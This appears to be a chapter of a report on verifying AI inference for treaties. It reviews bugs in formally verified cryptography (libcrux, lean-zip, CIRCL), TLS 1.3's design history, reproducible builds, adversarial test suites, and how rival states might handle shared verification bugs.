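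ML-KEM shortens some numbers before sending them, and the receiver expands them again. To expand a 4-bit number, the receiver multiplies it by 3,329 and divides by 16, rounding to the nearest whole number. If a program's division always rounds down, it can get this result by adding 8, half the divisor, before dividing. Cryspen's specification instead added 1,664, which is the right amount for shortening, where the divisor is 3,329. As a result, it expanded 1 to 312 instead of 208, and 0 to 104 instead of 0.

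The two formulas disagree on every input for four of the five number lengths that ML-KEM uses, and on about 31% of inputs for the fifth, 11 bits. Symbolic Software writes that they disagree on every input, which is wrong for 11-bit numbers.

The other specification error was a missing conversion. ML-KEM converts lists of 256 numbers to a form in which it can multiply them quickly, and it has to convert the product back before adding anything in the ordinary form. The specification of encryption left out the conversion back for one of the two parts of the encrypted message, although the specification of decryption included the corresponding step.

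In both cases the running code did the correct calculation, but the definition in the specification was wrong. The code therefore could not have been proved to match the definition, and an honest attempt at the proofs would have exposed the errors. This contradicts Symbolic Software's argument that even finished proofs would have shown only that the code matched the wrong definition. The errors survived from August 2024 because the build settings made the proof checker accept the module linking the code to the specification without checking it.

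The false statement was a lemma, an intermediate step in a proof, that a function for reading 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, returns only 0 or 1. That bound was right for a neighbouring function that reads single bits, and the programmer had probably copied it from there. The lemma's module was marked as slow to verify, and the build accepted such modules without checking them. Symbolic Software searched the project's files and found no automated run that turned full checking on. Bhargavan had written that every change must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it. If the search missed nothing, those verification runs passed the slow modules without checking them.

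Users had no easy way to learn this. Cryspen's status table marked the module as fully verified for correctness, and a July 2025 version of the package description in Cryspen's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024) listed it as formally verified. But a comment at the top of the file gave it a lower status.

### Later findings and repairs

Five days later Symbolic Software (2026) reported three errors in Cryspen's implementation of ML-DSA, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. In two cases the running code departed from the standard, and both were fixed by early March. The third error was an incorrect specification of a multiplication instruction. Cryspen's proofs took that specification as an axiom, so every proof that used it relied on a false assumption about the processor.

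In March, Symbolic Software turned to Cryspen's TLS software. The code that connects libcrux to a popular TLS library rejected about three quarters of valid signatures of a common type. Each signature contains two numbers, and the standard format puts an extra zero byte in front of about half of these numbers. The code did not expect that byte, so it accepted only signatures in which neither number had one. A test with ten valid signatures would have missed the bug only about once in a million tries. The same code left the authentication tag off messages sent under TLS 1.2. Symbolic Software describes this as the loss of all protection against alteration, but notes that the receiver would refuse the messages, so the practical effect is a failed connection.

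Bertie, Cryspen's TLS 1.3 implementation, had been a subject of verification research. According to Symbolic Software, its client checked the server's signature but never checked whether the certificate came from a trusted authority or named the right site. Anyone who controlled the network could therefore have impersonated a site with a certificate they had made themselves. The research dealt with the cryptography of the handshake, and a theorem about that cryptography can hold even if the client accepts impostors. Bhargavan's post lists Bertie among projects that vary in how ready they are for use.

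Cryspen has since promised to publish an advisory for every release that fixes a bug, starting in February 2026. The introduction in its *libcrux* now describes more carefully which parts have proofs and advises people to ask before using the library in production, though the package's one-line description is still "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library". Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) explains that the company moved its cryptographic engineering to a new firm in June, and Symbolic Software's later texts use the new name. In July RustSec listed another flaw, an authentication tag check that did not run in constant time. Bhargavan had warned that Cryspen does not prove the compiled library free of timing leaks.

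In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, nine in unproved code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. He found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. In his view, the projects differ in how they use documentation, automatic runs of the proofs and clear statements of what the proofs cover to manage the problem.

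### A proved compression program

A similar but less disputed case in Lean is lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte with lean-zip and then decompressing the result returns the original. That theorem covers only files that lean-zip made itself, whereas an attacker would send files made in some other way.

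*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes a test from April 2026. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation from a verified program so that an AI agent looking for bugs would not learn it was verified and give up. Over a weekend, the agent ran the program almost 106 million times on deliberately odd inputs and found two bugs.

One bug was in the archive header parser, about which nobody had proved anything. The parser used the file size stated in the header without checking it against the actual file, so a huge false size made the program run out of memory and crash. Heartbleed came from a similar mistake, but this bug did not leak data.

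The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program requested an enormous block of memory, the size calculation wrapped around to a small number, so the runtime reserved a tiny block and the program could write past its end. At the time of the blog post, the bug affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending.

The lean-zip theorem is still true despite the overflow. It describes the program as Lean's logic defines it, where memory cannot overflow, and it holds for the compiled program only if the runtime behaves accordingly. The blogger had taken the announcement of lean-zip to mean that Lean guaranteed a program free of implementation bugs, and by that standard the overflow does count against the proof. SymCrypt's proofs do not depend on Lean's runtime when the library is in use, because Microsoft ships compiled Rust and uses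 Lean only to check the proofs.

The blogger considers the absence of memory errors in lean-zip's own code the more remarkable result. It is less clear how much the theorems contributed to it, because the agent attributed it to Lean's type system, which constrains every Lean program, whether or not anyone proves a theorem about it. The testing tools mostly detect crashes and misuse of memory, so they give weaker evidence that the output is correct.

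The test itself shows how easily people apply the word "verified" too broadly. The code left after the removals included the archive reader, which had no proofs, but the blogger had set up the test believing that only verified code remained and that any bug would be an error in that code.

### What the word "verified" covers

The evidence that proofs work is fairly good. Fonseca and colleagues searched for months without finding a protocol bug, and random testing of CompCert found errors only in its unproved parts. The libcrux findings also fit this pattern, since none of Kobeissi's 13 vulnerabilities is a wrong result produced by code with a finished, checked proof. Bhargavan's sentence about the verified code is correct in that narrow sense.

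Symbolic Software's criticism is strongest on what users could have known. Users install the whole library, including its unproved code, and a counter that restarts there exposes their messages as surely as a mistake in the cipher would. Someone who reads "formally verified" on the package has no reason to suspect that the checker skipped some of the proofs. Fonseca's redundancy argument also fails for skipped proofs, because a proof is a second safeguard only if somebody checks it.

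The flaws are a poor argument against verification itself, because most of them are ordinary mistakes that unverified libraries also make, and skipping the proofs would not have prevented any of them. They do justify more precise claims, which Bhargavan also asks for in his post.

### Questions to ask of a verification claim

A reader who meets the claim that some software is verified can ask its makers the following questions.

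1. Which functions have proofs, and what code lies between them and the user? A percentage of proved lines is a poor guide, because a few hundred unproved lines at the boundary caused most of the bugs in the distributed systems.
2. Which properties do the proofs establish? Correct output, freedom from memory errors, secrecy and constant running time are separate properties. Neither Verdi nor Chapar set out to prove that its servers would keep responding, and most of their shim bugs made servers crash or hang.
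3. Who has checked the specification, apart from the people who wrote it? If the specification can run as a program, they can try it on published examples. The ML-KEM formula would have failed on the number 0.
4. What happens if someone deliberately breaks the code? If the proof still passes, as it did after the seven-line change to IronFleet, the specification does not require whatever the change removed.
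5. Which statements does the checker accept without proof? The list should include axioms about processor instructions and every module that the build skips.
6. Does the full proof run automatically on every change, and can an outsider run it on the exact version they are about to install?
7. Do the proof tools reject a false theorem? Fonseca and colleagues recommend trying one on the actual machines that build the software, since a broken installation may approve everything.
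8. How have people tested the unproved parts, and on which processors? The tests need expected answers from an independent source, or they will repeat the program's own mistakes.
9. Where do the makers announce flaws, and do the notices cover the package that users install as well as the internal component where the fault lay?

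## Specifications, reference implementations and tests that AI verification would need

Many of the bugs described so far were found in software that people already relied on. Programs for verifying AI workloads are still mostly prototypes, so their designers can look for errors before a customer or a government depends on the programs. The designers of TLS 1.3, the newest version of the protocol, also looked for errors before people depended on it.

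### How TLS 1.3 changed before its release

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, maintains TLS. Van der Merwe's doctoral thesis, *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (2018), describes a cycle in versions up to 1.2 in which the IETF released a standard, researchers broke it, and the IETF patched it.

One such flaw became public in 2009. TLS let the two sides run a second handshake inside an open connection. An attacker could connect to a server, send some text, and then pass on an honest client's handshake as the second one. The server would then attribute the attacker's text to the client. The IETF published an extension that tied the two handshakes together, but in 2014 the Triple Handshake attack bypassed it by using the shortened handshake that TLS offers returning clients. Several papers had proved the handshake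 secure, but none had fully considered how different handshakes interact.

Some responses to attacks moved users to equally weak encryption. After a 2011 attack on CBC encryption, many sites switched to RC4, an older cipher. Researchers already knew that RC4's output was not quite random, and in 2013 others used that weakness to attack TLS. The IETF banned RC4 in March 2015, when about three quarters of the 150,000 sites in one survey still allowed it.

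According to van der Merwe, the TLS community usually wanted to see a working attack before replacing a weak component, partly because any change had to work with a huge number of existing clients and servers. For example, it kept the padding format that Bleichenbacher had attacked because a stronger one would have been incompatible with earlier versions.

The IETF asked researchers to attack the design of TLS 1.3 before its release. Work began in the spring of 2014, and the IETF published 29 drafts before the final standard came out in August 2018, according to *A Cryptographic Analysis of the TLS 1.3 Handshake Protocol* (Dowling, Fischlin and colleagues, 2021). The drafts removed RC4, CBC and the second handshake, and made the protocol easier to analyse. In TLS 1.2, the key that protects the user's data also encrypts the last messages of the handshake, so the handshake doesn't meet the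 usual mathematical definition of a secure key exchange. TLS 1.3 uses separate keys for the two purposes.

In October 2015 van der Merwe and three colleagues modelled draft 10 of TLS 1.3 in Tamarin, the tool later used on WPA2. The draft did not yet let a returning client prove its identity with a certificate, but they expected the IETF to add this feature and included it in their model. They found that this would let an attacker impersonate the client. They reported the problem to the IETF's mailing list in *Revision 10* (2015), and draft 11 added the feature with a fix. Another team analysed draft 10 at about the same time and found it secure, presumably because its model covered only what the draft contained.

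Some findings led to warnings instead of changes. TLS 1.3 lets a returning client send data in its first message, and an attacker can record that message and send it again. An analysis of draft 18 described a serious case of this. The IETF kept the feature because it saves time, but the standard now warns about repeated messages.

#### The Selfie attack

Eight months after the release, Drucker and Gueron's *Selfie* described a flaw that the proofs had missed. Two machines can use a secret key agreed in advance instead of certificates. Each then assumes that anyone who knows the key is the other machine. If they use the key for both incoming and outgoing connections, an attacker can send a machine's own messages back to it, and the machine will mistake itself for the other one.

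Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the attack on OpenSSL and traced it to an assumption in the proofs, so it exploited a modelling gap. Sethi (2019) told the IETF's mailing list that such shared keys were rather rare and that the paper's remedy was to give every party its own identity. Dowling and colleagues have since revised their model so that each key's holders have fixed roles.

Their proof for the final TLS 1.3 standard still excludes several things, including alerts (the messages that report errors) and how the two sides choose algorithms and versions. *TLS 1.3 modelled in Tamarin*, the annotated copy of the standard that goes with the Tamarin work, also lists alerts as excluded. These theorems therefore give programmers little help in avoiding leaks through error messages, such as padding oracles.

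### What the specification must define

Researchers could attack a draft specification for AI verification before anyone builds on it. The table lists seven things the specification would have to define, each with a reported failure.

| Item | What to define | Reported failure |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical environment | The chip, software versions, batch size and order of additions behind each result | None of 198 popular compressed models came with a full record of how its publisher built it |
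| Hashing | Every value the verifier uses, and its place in the hash before each challenge | Six proof systems left out a value, so a dishonest prover could choose it late |
| Byte formats | One way to write each value, with all others invalid | Cryspen's TLS code rejected about three quarters of valid signatures over an extra zero byte |
| Behaviour on error | Which errors end the check, what a rejection discloses, and to whom | Padding errors leaked secrets, and WhatsApp's checking software carried on without an approval |
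| Thresholds | The permitted error, who sets it, and which runs count as honest | Token-DiFR could hardly detect 8-bit attention data once the honest runs included a second serving program |
| Freshness | The verifier's random value and the age at which evidence expires | WhatsApp's phones could not tell an old attestation report from a new one |
| Updates | Who approves new versions, and which checks run again | Starknet's verifier lost two protections after its audit |

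zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 1* describes faults related to two of these items in CIRCL, Cloudflare's experimental cryptography library. One of CIRCL's proof systems hashes the numbers in the claim to get the challenge. The function that turned those numbers into bytes dropped the minus sign, so 5 and −5 would have produced the same hash. The verifier could therefore accept a genuine proof of one claim as proof of a different, false one. CIRCL now rejects any number outside the permitted range before hashing it.

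The same verifier also read the length of the random challenge from the proof, so a dishonest prover could set it to a single bit and guess the challenge half the time. In a check of AI workloads, the corresponding settings would be the number of layers or records to sample and the permitted numerical difference, and these have to come from the verifier or the agreement.

Existing specifications for AI models cover only part of the numerical environment. Liu and Tsai describe a proposal to the IETF that would record hashes of the original weights, the compressed file and the compression program. A hash can be used to recognise a program, but not to build an equivalent one on a different machine. None of the specifications they examined requires the publisher to tie the calibration data to the compressed file. Liu and Tsai recommend a signed list of all the inputs, including easily forgotten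 ones such as the conversation template, which Karvonen and colleagues found in their audit was out of date at two companies.

### Reference implementations and independent ones

Programmers can use a reference implementation to settle details that the written specification leaves open. If they are unsure which values to hash, they can run it and compare its output with their own. A reference implementation can also bring a proof closer to real code. Researchers who analysed draft 18 of TLS 1.3 wrote RefTLS, which communicates with ordinary TLS software, and could extract a model for a proof tool from its code.

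Mistakes in a reference implementation can spread to the programs based on it. The reference Rust code for FrodoKEM contained a comparison function that could miss differences between two lists. A line-by-line translation into another language would have reproduced the bug, and tests based on the reference program's answers would have missed it. For AI inference, where the developer's own code often serves as the standard, a written specification would have to take precedence over that code.

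The IETF requires at least two independent implementations that work together before it promotes a standard to its highest level. If two teams can build compatible programs from the same document, the document is probably clear enough. TLS 1.3's developers began comparing their programs in May 2016, more than two years before its release. For AI verification, two teams could each build a prover and a verifier from the specification alone, and each team's verifier would have to accept evidence from the other team's prover.

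Such a trial mostly tests completeness, because both programs are trying to follow the protocol. Two verifiers that skip the same check would still pass.

### Tests that play the dishonest prover

Wycheproof is a public collection of inputs for testing cryptographic software. Google engineers, including Daniel Bleichenbacher, started it, and the community project C2SP now maintains it. According to Trail of Bits, each entry contains an input, the correct result, and a label of valid, invalid or acceptable. Many of the invalid inputs imitate known attacks. C2SP used to publish programs that ran these tests on other people's libraries, but this caught flaws only after developers had added them, and perhaps released them. It now asks developers to run the tests themselves on every change.

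Trail of Bits' *We found cryptography bugs in the elliptic library using Wycheproof* (2025) reports what an intern found in elliptic, a JavaScript library with more than 10 million downloads a week. Of five vulnerabilities, two were serious:

- A signature contains a number that must be smaller than a fixed limit. The library never checked this, so anyone with a valid signature could make a second one for the same message.
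- The library turned the hash of a message into a number, which removed any zeros at the front, and then miscalculated the number's length. It therefore rejected valid signatures on about one message in 4.3 billion.

Random testing would almost never have found the second bug. Wycheproof found it because somebody had searched for a message whose hash starts with enough zeros to trigger it.

A similar collection for AI verification could include a small model, some prompts and the exact expected results. It could also include false claims that a verifier must reject, such as a shortened reply, a proof for the wrong weights or a record with one altered bit. Developers could then test every new verifier against the false claims that people had already thought of.

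#### zkvmBlast

zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* (2026) describes a tool for testing zkVMs, the systems that prove that a program ran correctly. The tool gives the same program to several zkVMs and to Spike, a simulator that serves as the reference for RISC-V, the type of processor they imitate. It then compares how each run ended, what the processor's registers held, and whether the zkVM could prove the run.

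It found seven bugs in three systems, SP1, Pico and OpenVM. Three affected completeness. For example, a RISC-V processor has a register that always holds zero and discards anything written to it. SP1 and Pico correctly ran programs that wrote to this register, but could not prove the runs if the discarded number was not zero. The other four were errors in running the program, such as continuing after a jump to an address where the processor should have stopped. A later step caught each of these errors, so none led to a proof of a false result. In one case OpenVM reported that the proof was complete, and the problem appeared only during verification.

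zkSecurity looked for soundness bugs in SP1, OpenVM and RISC Zero by altering each prover to introduce one error, such as a wrong sum, and giving the resulting proof to the unmodified verifier. The method reproduced a known soundness bug in RISC Zero, which confirmed that it works, but found no new ones. It requires changes to each prover's source code, so it is harder to extend to other systems than the comparison with Spike.

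Researchers proving correctness have focused less on completeness. The companies Succinct and Nethermind proved that the equations for the core of a newer version of SP1 allow only correct executions. They did not try to prove that the system could handle every correct execution, and it turned out to fail on certain legal jumps. A blockchain that required a proof for every block could stall on a program with such a jump. Under a treaty, the same kind of failure would leave an honest government unable to prove a true claim.

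### What AI auditors found in CIRCL

The two bugs in CIRCL were among seven that zkSecurity found with AI models. People confirmed each one, and Cloudflare fixed them all. The table compares the AI's rating of each bug with Cloudflare's.

| Bug | AI's rating | Cloudflare's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding in the calculation of key shares | Critical | Low |
| Challenge length read from the proof | High | Low |
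| No check that jointly signed messages differ | Medium | High |
| Minus sign dropped before hashing | High | Low |
| Missing shared key accepted | Medium | Medium |
| Overflow and rounding when combining signatures | High | Medium |
| Access rule met by half of an "and" condition | Critical | Critical |

The AI overrated four bugs, underrated one and agreed with Cloudflare on two. For the underrated one, it named the well-known attack that the missing check allows, but lowered the rating because the calling program was supposed to do the check.

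Cloudflare's ratings are also an imperfect standard because they reflect the effect on its own services. It rated the challenge length bug low although the bug makes the proof worthless, and another company that relied on that proof could reasonably rate the bug critical. Neither rating would determine how serious the bug is for an AI treaty.

Ordinary use would never have revealed the access rule bug. To require two conditions, the program should split a secret *s* into a random number *r* for one condition and *s* − *r* for the other, so only someone who meets both can add the parts to recover *s*. CIRCL gave all of *s* to one condition and zero to the other. The parts still added up to *s*, so everyone with the right permissions could read their messages, but so could people who met only the condition that received *s*.

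Claude Opus 4.6 found five of the bugs and GPT-5.3 found one, both with instructions from zkSecurity's experts. zkSecurity's own auditing agent found the access rule bug. When zkSecurity repeated the scan a few weeks later with newer versions of both models, GPT found most of the bugs and Claude did most of the confirming, so comparisons of particular models soon go out of date.

Checking the results of an AI audit takes more effort than producing them. zkSecurity scanned over 200 projects and found more than a thousand possible bugs, each of which an expert must check. Its newer tool for Circom circuits detected up to 66 of 70 known bugs when given the faulty circuits, but at most 40 of 56 when it had to search whole projects. An AI audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is sound.

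### Rebuilding the program that does the checking

Auditors and proof checkers usually examine source code, but a verifier runs the compiled program. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. An outsider can then rebuild the program and confirm that it came from the code the auditors read. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, points out that this can also expose tampering during the build, as happened at the software company SolarWinds.

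Meta could not offer this for WhatsApp's servers. Under an agreement between states, each government could compile the checking program itself and compare the results, so none would have to install a file that another had built.

Debian, a free operating system that volunteers maintain, has the most detailed figures. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) reports results for Debian's next release from a service that rebuilds the packages Debian distributes, using Debian's records of how it built them. In May 2026 the service reproduced 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors and 98.3% of those that are the same on every processor. In a stricter test, the Reproducible Builds project deliberately varied the build conditions and reproduced 95.4% of the PC packages.

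The two tests serve different purposes. In a message to Debian's developers, Gevers (2026) wrote that what matters to users is whether someone can reproduce the files they actually run. Varying the conditions helps programmers find what causes differences, most often timestamps and folder names that the compiler copies into the file.

Debian's volunteers have worked on reproducible builds since about 2014 and have fixed more than 4,300 bugs. In May 2026 they began to enforce reproducibility. Gevers announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that Debian would hold back new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing packages that stop being reproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions.

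Levsen warns that insecure software remains insecure even if it builds reproducibly. A malicious compiler would also put the same malicious code into every copy. He urged his audience to run their own rebuilding services, so that nobody would have to trust only his.

AI software is further behind on reproducible builds. Much of it consists of Python packages, and Cannon wrote in August 2026 that Python still has no defined way to build packages reproducibly. NVIDIA's proprietary routines are even harder to reproduce, because outsiders don't have the source code.

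### What to prove first

Proving everything at once would take too much work, so it makes sense to start with small pieces of code whose failure would do the most damage.

1. **Comparison and release.** This code decides whether two results match and what leaves the building, so a bug here could defeat the whole check. The theorems can be short, like the three-line one about FrodoKEM's comparison function.
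2. **Parsers.** These programs read data from the other side, as OpenSSL's heartbeat code did. EverParse can already generate verified parsers.
3. **Proof verifiers.** Verified libraries already cover much of the arithmetic, but the theorem also has to include the order of hashing, because that is where most of the known errors were. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, runs a project to verify zkVMs and hopes to have them free of bugs by 2027.
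4. **Numerical kernels.** These are the largest and change most often, and the published proofs ignore rounding. Until that changes, comparing results from different programs and chips is the more practical check.

TrustGuard's Sentry suggests that a separate checking unit can stay small even when the computer it checks is large. The theorems should also cover completeness where possible.

There are good arguments against doing much of this now. TLS 1.3 took more than four years, although its designers had two decades of experience with earlier versions. Proof systems for AI are changing much faster. A team that had verified the software for zkLLM in 2024 would now have correct code for a system far slower than Sable. Correctness proofs can also discourage improvements to a design, because people must repair the proofs after each one.

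AI models have made proofs easier to produce, but people still have to read and agree on the specifications, and no proof about code covers hardware attacks such as TEE.fail. Baker and colleagues add that it is hard to know which technical rules would achieve a policy's aims, so a government could fund a flawless check of compliance with a rule that doesn't achieve them.

However, governments may need the software in less than four years. Baker and colleagues mention the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led to quick international cooperation. After a comparable shock involving AI, negotiators would have to use whatever already existed. A specification and test inputs take far less work than proofs, and much of both would survive a change of proof system. The comparison code and parsers are worth proving correct early for the same reason, while proofs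 about kernels can wait until the designs settle.

### Who is working on it

Most public work deals with one part of the problem. Anthropic and Solberg have built proof systems, Karvonen and colleagues have tested tolerant re-execution, and Cankaya has built an emulator and drafted a complete system. The Ethereum Foundation, which partly funded zkvmBlast, is interested in blockchains, but AI proof systems reuse some of the same code. There does not yet seem to be a common specification for checking AI inference or a shared set of invalid test cases.

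Baker and colleagues say verification still needs open designs for security features in AI chips, small computing clusters that both sides can secure, and enclosures that reveal tampering. They also call for trials with volunteer companies and for teams that try to defeat the proposals. They name government AI security institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the US military's research agency, as possible funders.

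### Repairing a bug that rivals share

Security researchers usually report a bug privately, give the developers some time to fix it, and then publish it. Trail of Bits gave elliptic's developers 90 days. The developers fixed the missing limit on the day of the report, without telling the public. They did not respond to repeated messages about the rejected signatures. That bug was still there in November 2025, more than a year after it was published.

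This practice assumes that whoever finds a bug wants it fixed. A government that found a way to pass off false claims, or to read another country's secrets, might prefer not to report it. A private report to one side would give that side a temporary advantage, and a silent fix like elliptic's could look like tampering.

There seems to be no established practice for how rival states should handle a bug in a verification program, but parts of one could come from existing practices. A party that finds a bug could report it to all the others at the same time. The parties would then suspend the affected check, as Cantina recommends for blockchains, and rely on other evidence such as inspections and interviews in the meantime. Each party would build the corrected program from the same source code, compare the resulting files with the others', and rerun all the tests and proofs. The parties would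 then use the corrected program to re-examine the stored records.

No procedure can prove that a government has reported every bug it knows. Public code at least makes a secret bug less valuable, because somebody else may find it. Two teams found Heartbleed within two weeks of each other, and about three months after Trail of Bits found the bug that made the elliptic library reject valid signatures, Bleichenbacher found it independently.
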